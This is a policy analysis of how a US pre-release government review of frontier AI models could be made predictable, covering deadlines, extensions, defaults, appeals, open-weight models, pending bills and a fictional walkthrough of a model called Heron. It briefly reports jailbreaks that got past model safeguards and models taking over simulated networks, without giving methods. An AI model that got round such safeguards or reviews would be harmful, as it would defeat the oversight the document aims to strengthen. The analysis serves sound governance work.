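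BIS reported that it processed about 30,500 applications in 2025 and took 62 days on average, "significantly less than the 90-day statutory benchmark". The average was 38 days in 2023 and 60 in 2024. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reports that the bureau processed nearly 38,000 applications in fiscal 2023, so the average review now takes longer even though the bureau handles about a fifth fewer applications.

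The fall government shutdown explains some of the delay in 2025. During the shutdown, the bureau prioritized licenses urgently needed for national security or to protect life and property, and exporters had to email it to request faster treatment, the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg noted. But reviews were already slow. In the first half of the year, licenses to export chips to allies such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom took an average of 76 days, according to chip industry data cited by Transport Topics.

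Exporters describe much longer waits. In a 2026 survey by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, 58% of respondents reported average reviews of more than 180 days and 31% reported waits of more than 300, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* found that companies also had less information about where their applications stood. Chip companies were overrepresented in the survey, so the results do not represent exporters as a whole.

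Some companies told the US-China Business Council that they had been waiting one to two years for export licenses. In the council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China industry survey* (2026), 56% of respondents said comparable applications had taken one to three months before this administration. Only 30% thought the bureau largely or moderately followed its own procedures and timelines, while 47% thought the other agencies involved followed theirs.

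The official average and the surveys can both be right. If 90% of applications took 28 days and the other 10% took a year, the average would be about 62 days. But an application doesn't count toward the average until officials decide it. A bureau that approved routine exports quickly and set difficult ones aside could report an average well within its limit for years.

Understaffing is part of the problem. A July letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) said that the Commerce Department had lost roughly 20% of its staff, and cited reports that officials were holding some routine applications indefinitely. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies GAO Says* (2025) had already reported that Congress's audit office found the bureau had made no long-term workforce plan since 2016, although its workload had grown. Bureau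 officials blamed unpredictable budgets. Some of the delay may also be deliberate, since an administration can use a pending license as leverage in trade talks.

In an ordinary export review, officials mostly decide whether a particular buyer should have a product, and they rarely need to test the product itself. This is more like approving customers for a limited preview of an AI model than examining a new model. The bureau's record is therefore a warning mainly about customer approval, which doesn't require testers.

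Commerce lifted the controls on Anthropic's models after 18 days, much faster than its 62-day average for a license, but a cabinet secretary was handling the case. If Anthropic had applied for an ordinary license and waited the average time, it would have had an answer in mid-August, more than a month after OpenAI released GPT-5.6.

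## What a stable and predictable review requires

The June order sets a maximum length for the AI review but leaves out most of the kinds of rules that let companies plan around a merger or drug review. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepted that the government may reasonably review powerful models before release, and proposed judging the review by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could find out how it works. Officials could publish most of the missing rules in a few pages without revealing how they test models.

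### A published test for coverage

A developer can't decide whether to leave time for the review if it doesn't know whether its model is covered. If the test for coverage is secret, officials can also decide whether a model is covered after they have seen whose it is. De Mooy argued that developers should be able to predict coverage before they finish training.

She compared AI with encryption. For decades, export rules for encryption products have used published thresholds, such as key length in bits, so that companies could look up whether the rules applied to them. The government has kept its methods of assessing the products classified.

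The nearest equivalent for AI is the computing power used in training. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would cover general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. Developers can calculate that figure in advance, but it is a poor measure of hacking ability. Better training methods also let a model reach the same ability with less computing. The bill would let officials raise the threshold but not lower it, so a model trained below it might never be covered, even if it could break into company networks.

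Officials could combine a public screen with secret tests. A model would need a review if its training compute exceeded a published threshold, or if it could do a publicly specified type of task, such as taking over a simulated company network without help. Testers would then use classified tasks to measure how dangerous it was.

Publishing the screen would give attackers little help. The British institute has already published how often GPT-6.2 Astra took over a hardened network, how long it took and what it cost. Nobody could learn how to repeat the attack from a rule that such a model needs a review. The exact tasks, working exploits and any weaknesses found in government networks should stay secret, because attackers could use them and developers could train their models on the answers.

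A company might still keep a model just below the published threshold to avoid the review. Testers could check some of the models that fall just below it, and officials could update the screen on fixed dates with a few months' notice.

Developers also need to know what counts as failing. When Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards, industry and government had not agreed on how severe a jailbreak had to be to cause alarm. A source told Axios that a shared standard might have prevented the export controls. Such a standard could distinguish jailbreaks that work on one kind of request from those that work on nearly all requests, and count only help that attackers can't already get from other models.

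### Notice and the start of the clock

If a developer submits a model without notice, a testing team may not be available and the testers may not have secure accounts. Developers could give notice about 30 days before handing over a model, including the expected date and the results of the public screen. The notice should be confidential because developers may worry about leaks, and they should be able to change the date without penalty.

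The review period should start on the day testers can run the version the developer intends to release. If it started when the developer submitted its paperwork, testers could lose several days to a broken copy. But if the start depends on officials accepting a filing, they can delay the review without missing a deadline. Foreign investment filings, for example, wait several days for acceptance.

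A completeness check with its own deadline would limit that problem. Officials would have two business days to compare the file with a published list of required items, which might include the developer's test results and a description of its safeguards. If they raised no objection by then, the file would count as complete. A company submitting its first frontier model would be most likely to fail this check, so officials should be willing to look at a draft beforehand.

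A developer could wait out a fixed deadline by answering questions slowly, so the agency needs a rule for pausing the clock. If any question could pause it, officials could gain time by asking a new one on day 13. Only one written list of questions, sent by day five, could therefore pause the clock, and only while the developer's answers were late. Testers could ask more questions after that, but the clock would keep running. A government shutdown should not pause it either, because a two-week review could then last two months.

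Developers often repair safeguards during a review, and the review period should keep running while they do. If a developer trains the model further, the period should restart, because the earlier capability results may no longer apply.

### A short first stage

Every model would get a first stage of up to 14 days, and only hard cases would go on to a second stage of up to 16 more. This would keep the order's 30-day maximum without making it the normal length. In the first stage, testers would run automated capability tests and attack the safeguards. The second stage would be for retesting fixes, investigating an unfamiliar capability or settling a disagreement with the developer.

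Officials would have to justify a second stage with a specific finding or an unfinished test. A model's general power would not be enough, since every covered model is powerful. Even under this rule, most covered models might be hard cases that need a second stage. The two-week limit would then mean little, so officials should publish the share of reviews that go to a second stage.

### If time runs out

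Under OpenAI's June proposal, a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline, and De Mooy also wants release to be the default. Officials who wanted to keep restricting a model would have to invoke a defined legal power and state their reasons. Developers would then know the latest possible launch date, and no official could hold back a model by ignoring it.

Fatima Faisal Khan, of the Institute for Security and Technology, published a line-by-line markup of OpenAI's blueprint on June 18. She pointed out that CAISI would miss the most deadlines when it had the most models to test, so the requirement would have the least force "when capacity is thinnest". Automatic release also gives officials a reason to let the deadline pass without a decision, because anyone who clears a model may take the blame if criminals later misuse it. Developers could gain by submitting models when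 testers are busiest.

If a missed deadline meant automatic refusal, a backlog would block models that nobody had examined. The agency would have less reason to hire testers, because the delays would fall on developers and their customers. An administration could also block a company it disliked by doing nothing, and the company would have no decision to appeal. Drugmakers face the same default, but the FDA has usually met more than 90% of its deadlines.

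How much harm either default does depends on how often testers are late. Take the earlier example of 36 models a year arriving at random times, with two testing teams:

| Average testing time | Unfinished after 14 days | Unfinished after 21 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 62%, or about 22 models a year | 48%, or about 17 |
| 1 week | 17%, or about 6 models a year | 7%, or about 2 |

If tests take two weeks on average, both defaults work badly. Depending on the default, about 22 models a year would either go on sale before testers had finished or stay off the market because testers were busy. If tests take one week on average, only about six a year would be affected.

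Under a middle course, the limited preview would continue after day 14, and general release would wait only if a named official signed an extension. If nobody signed, the developer could release the model to everyone. An official with serious doubts could therefore delay release without having to prove within two weeks that the model was dangerous. Khan also suggested a time-limited extension in place of automatic release.

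The official would have to write down what the testers had found, what they still had to do and when they expected to finish. Sometimes the only reason for an extension would be that no team had been free. Allowing a single seven-day extension in those cases would be a reasonable compromise between automatic release when testers are overloaded and an open-ended ban. In the example with one-week tests, it would reduce the number of unfinished reviews from about six a year to about two. Those two models would still go on sale before testing was finished, so teams should test for the most dangerous abilities first and complete the other tests after release.

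A further extension would require evidence about the model itself, such as a serious jailbreak that the developer had not fixed, and a more senior official would have to sign it. It could last up to nine days, for a maximum of 30 days in total. After that, the government would have to allow the release or use a legal power that a court could review.

A 30-day limit would have forced a much earlier decision on GPT-5.6. If testers had a working copy from about May 26, when the government's previews began, the 30 days would have ended around June 25. The limited preview opened the next day. General release came two weeks later, and no official published a reason for the wait.

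Extensions could become routine, because an official who signs one takes less risk than an official who allows a release. Publishing the number of extensions and the reasons for them would help, as would a rule against using the same reason twice. The FRONTIER Act has a similar rule for emergency orders, which would bar the Commerce Secretary from issuing a second provisional order without materially different facts.

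A longer preview also has a drawback, because each extra day increases the partners' advantage over other customers, and the government helps choose those partners. Officials should therefore publish the criteria for becoming a partner and let companies apply.

The biggest weakness is that the present review is voluntary, so developers could ignore an extension. Officials could give them a reason to wait by promising not to impose export controls over anything the review had already examined, unless new facts emerged. Companies get similar protection when the government clears a foreign investment.

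Congress would probably have to pass a law to make an extension binding. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, concluded that agencies would need new authority from Congress before they could require approval of AI models. They thought courts would probably accept such a system even if the First Amendment protects some AI software, partly because of its procedural safeguards. A short wait with a fixed end would presumably be easier to defend in court than an open-ended one.

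### Open-weight models

Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release, so releasing one by default is a much riskier mistake than releasing a hosted model by default. The August framework reportedly excludes open-weight models.

Other safeguards work less well once anyone can download a model. Khan noted that developers can't report incidents they have no way of observing. The off switch that the AI Kill Switch Act would require could not shut down downloaded copies.

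The default should therefore depend on the kind of release. A developer could offer a model on its own servers once the deadline passed, but would wait for a written answer before publishing the weights. Testers would examine an open-weight model without its safeguards, since users can remove them. If officials still objected after 30 days, they would need the same legal power to block the release as for any other model.

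This rule would fall mainly on American developers, because Chinese companies would keep publishing their weights. Officials could limit the damage by exempting any model that was no better at hacking than open models already available, since holding back a model that Kimi K3 can match would protect nobody.

### Reasons and appeals

De Mooy would limit the review to five outcomes: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a time-limited delay for more evidence, or a restriction under a named legal power. Officials would explain each decision in writing, with reference to published standards. Such explanations might have shown why Fable 5 was taken off the market over a narrow jailbreak while GPT-5.6 went on sale after British testers had found universal jailbreaks.

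If officials object that written reasons would expose classified methods or reveal to attackers which jailbreak had worked, they could give the full reasons to the developer's employees who have security clearances and publish a short version. De Mooy also wants yearly figures on how many models officials reviewed, how long they took and what they decided.

An appeal helps a developer only if it is decided before the wait would have ended. During a two-week review, an official who had no part in the decision could reconsider it within three working days. A court would be more suitable for restrictions that last longer than 30 days.

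The FRONTIER Act sets a timetable for appeals against its emergency orders. The Commerce Secretary could restrict a model with a provisional order if the model appeared to pose an imminent catastrophic risk, such as helping to cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. The provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order could last another 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. A developer could also ask at any time for an order to be lifted, and the Secretary would have to answer within 14 days.

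Before an order became final, the developer could challenge it in court only on constitutional grounds. A single provisional order could have kept Fable 5 shut down for the same 19 days without a judge considering whether Commerce was right. But Commerce would have had to state its preliminary reasons, give Anthropic a chance to fix the problem and notify Congress within three days.

### Protecting the model

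Spies have good reason to target an office that has access to every leading company's unreleased models. Testers can reduce the risk by running a model on the developer's servers, so that the weights never leave the company. But the developer might then see classified tests. Testing on government computers keeps those tests secret but requires building secure facilities, which Khan described as a significant project in its own right. Testers could use the developer's servers for unclassified tests and a secure government site for classified ones.

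People can leak secrets too. Khan argued that an agency can hardly build a credible testing team without hiring from the leading developers, and some of those people will later go back. She recommended keeping testers off cases involving their former employers and making them wait before taking certain jobs. These rules help protect companies' secrets from rivals but make it harder to recruit the few people who can do the work.

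### Updates after approval

One approval can't cover every later version of a model, and testers can't fully review every update. OpenAI's blueprint calls for clear thresholds for reevaluating new versions but does not propose any.

The FRONTIER Act requires developers to publish a new report after a "substantial modification", such as releasing the weights or letting customers fine-tune the model. The definition covers changes in how developers deploy a model, so it would include an open-weight release but might miss an update that only made a hosted model better at hacking. A workable rule would cover both by requiring a short set of automated tests for each update and a new 14-day review if the model gained a dangerous ability or became available in a riskier way. Developers could still split a large improvement into several small updates, so testers should compare each version with the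 last one that had a full review.

### What companies and lawmakers have proposed

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is a discussion draft dated June 2. It would bar states from enforcing certain AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act came out of the same effort, according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

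Two other House members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Rep. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes how the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a dangerous system slowed or shut down. A company that defied an emergency shutdown order could pay up to $20 million a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*.

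In August, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand and four other Democratic senators wrote to the administration about its "unpredictable approach". They asked what standards officials use, which agencies decide, what law they rely on and what companies can do if they disagree (Gioino, 2026, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*).

| Proposal | Status | Test before release | Power to stop a model | Check on that power |
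|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI blueprint | Company proposal, June | Required, with a deadline | None for the testers | Release allowed if the deadline passes |
| Anthropic framework | Company proposal, June | Required | Government could block or reverse a release | A process set by law |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June | Security testing | None reported | None reported |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced July 23; in committee | No government test | Emergency orders | Time limits, hearing, courts |
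| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced July 23 | No government test | Slowdown or shutdown orders | Response matched to severity |
| Center for American Progress | Recommendations, August | Clear process, no set length | Temporary restrictions | Disclosure, courts, possible override by Congress |
| Senators' letter | Questions to the administration, August | None proposed | Asks what law officials use | Asks what recourse companies have |

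OpenAI wants a government test that cannot stop a release, while Anthropic wants one that can, like the Federal Aviation Administration's approval of aircraft. The two House bills introduced in July include a power to stop dangerous models but no routine government test to find them. The Center for American Progress would apply its safeguards to any restriction, whatever law the government used, and would include open-weight models. A vote in Congress to override a restriction would probably take too long to help in a two-week review, but it could end a restriction that lasted for months.

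The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That rule might not have prevented the June letter to Anthropic. Commerce relied partly on the risk that the models would reach foreign military intelligence services, and it could argue that this was a separate reason to restrict them.

None of these bills is law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists only the bill's introduction and its referral to House committees. In mid-September, Everett and Gold's *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026) reported that Congress had essentially run out of time to act before the midterm elections. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that lawmakers had no consensus and that Trump still opposed regulation. Any bill that has not passed when this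 Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will have to be reintroduced.

The administration could publish a procedure in the meantime. Stan reported that more than 25 groups from the left and right had asked it to release the existing framework. But the next president could withdraw a procedure based only on an executive order, as Trump did with Biden's, so lasting rules would require a law.

### Doing without a release gate

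Some states regulate frontier developers without requiring approval before a model's release. The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and requires such reports within 72 hours. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

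The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, gives another reason, which is that companies know the most about their own models. The state therefore lets them design their safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence, and checks their claims. Lawmakers can then use that evidence to write better rules. The report acknowledges that California still needs fuller reports of serious incidents and more people who can evaluate models.

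These laws avoid the problems of queues and default rules, and they don't delay a launch. But an incident report arrives after something has gone wrong, and a published framework doesn't give a hospital time to patch its systems before attackers get a new model. The laws can complement a review, but they can't give defenders the head start that the government created this review to provide.

The FRONTIER Act would replace the parts of these state laws that overlap with it, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. Khan warned that if Congress overrides state laws before federal testing methods are ready, neither system could work for a time. The Act would also require the largest developers to hire licensed outside verifiers and give them access to company records at any time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to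 refer it to the Commerce Secretary.

Outside assessors have already begun working inside the leading companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff, and compared them to the examiners regulators place in banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes agreements with four organizations, each with a defined scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the organizations to delay publication.

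Assessors who follow a model through training can notice problems months before a government tester would see the model. But they are there because the company agreed to it, and they may not have access to classified tests. They would be most useful as a source of evidence for a short government review.

Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that White House officials were considering a new watchdog for frontier models, based on the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Such a watchdog could probably hire faster and pay more than a federal agency, but it would have to show that it was independent of the companies it tested.

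### One model from notice to release

Suppose a fictional company, Calder, plans the general release of its hosted model, Heron, for day 15, counting from the day testers get a working copy. In this example, the published standard allows a jailbreak to succeed on no more than five of 100 dangerous requests.

| Calendar day | Review clock | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days before access | Not running | Calder gives notice that Heron meets the public screen. The agency reserves a team. |
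| 4 days before access | Not running | Calder submits its file and a list of preview partners. |
| 2 days before access | Not running | Officials find that the file lacks a description of Heron's monitoring. Calder adds it the next day. |
| 1 | 1 | Testers log in to two working copies, one with safeguards and one without. |
| 2–5 | 2–5 | Heron takes over a simulated network in eight of ten runs. On day 5, testers send their list of questions, with answers due by day 7. |
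| 6 | 6 | The limited preview opens to 30 approved partners. |
| 8–9 | Stopped at 7 | Calder's answers are late. |
| 10 | 8 | Calder answers. Testers find a jailbreak that works on 30 of 100 requests and tell the company that day. |
| 14 | 12 | Calder delivers a repaired filter, and testers begin attacking it. |
| 16 | 14 | The retest is unfinished. The head of the testing office signs a seven-day extension and sends Calder the reasons. |
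| 19 | 17 | The jailbreak now works on two of 100 requests. |
| 20 | 18 | Officials allow the release on condition that Calder monitors for new versions of the jailbreak. |
| 21 | Ended | Calder releases Heron to everyone. |

Calder releases Heron six days late. Calder's late answers account for two of those days, and finishing the retest and writing the decision account for the other four. If the head of the testing office had not signed the extension, Calder could have released Heron on day 17 with a repair that nobody outside the company had finished checking.

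If the repair had failed, a more senior official could have extended the review until day 32, when the clock would have reached 30. After that, the government would have needed a legal order to keep Heron off the market. If Calder had also wanted to publish the weights, testers would have had to judge Heron by the eight successful attacks, because users could have removed the repaired filter.

Two months later, Calder finishes an update called Heron 1.1. It runs on Calder's servers with the same tools and safeguards. The automated tests take two days and show no new dangerous ability, so Calder releases the update on the third day without a full review.
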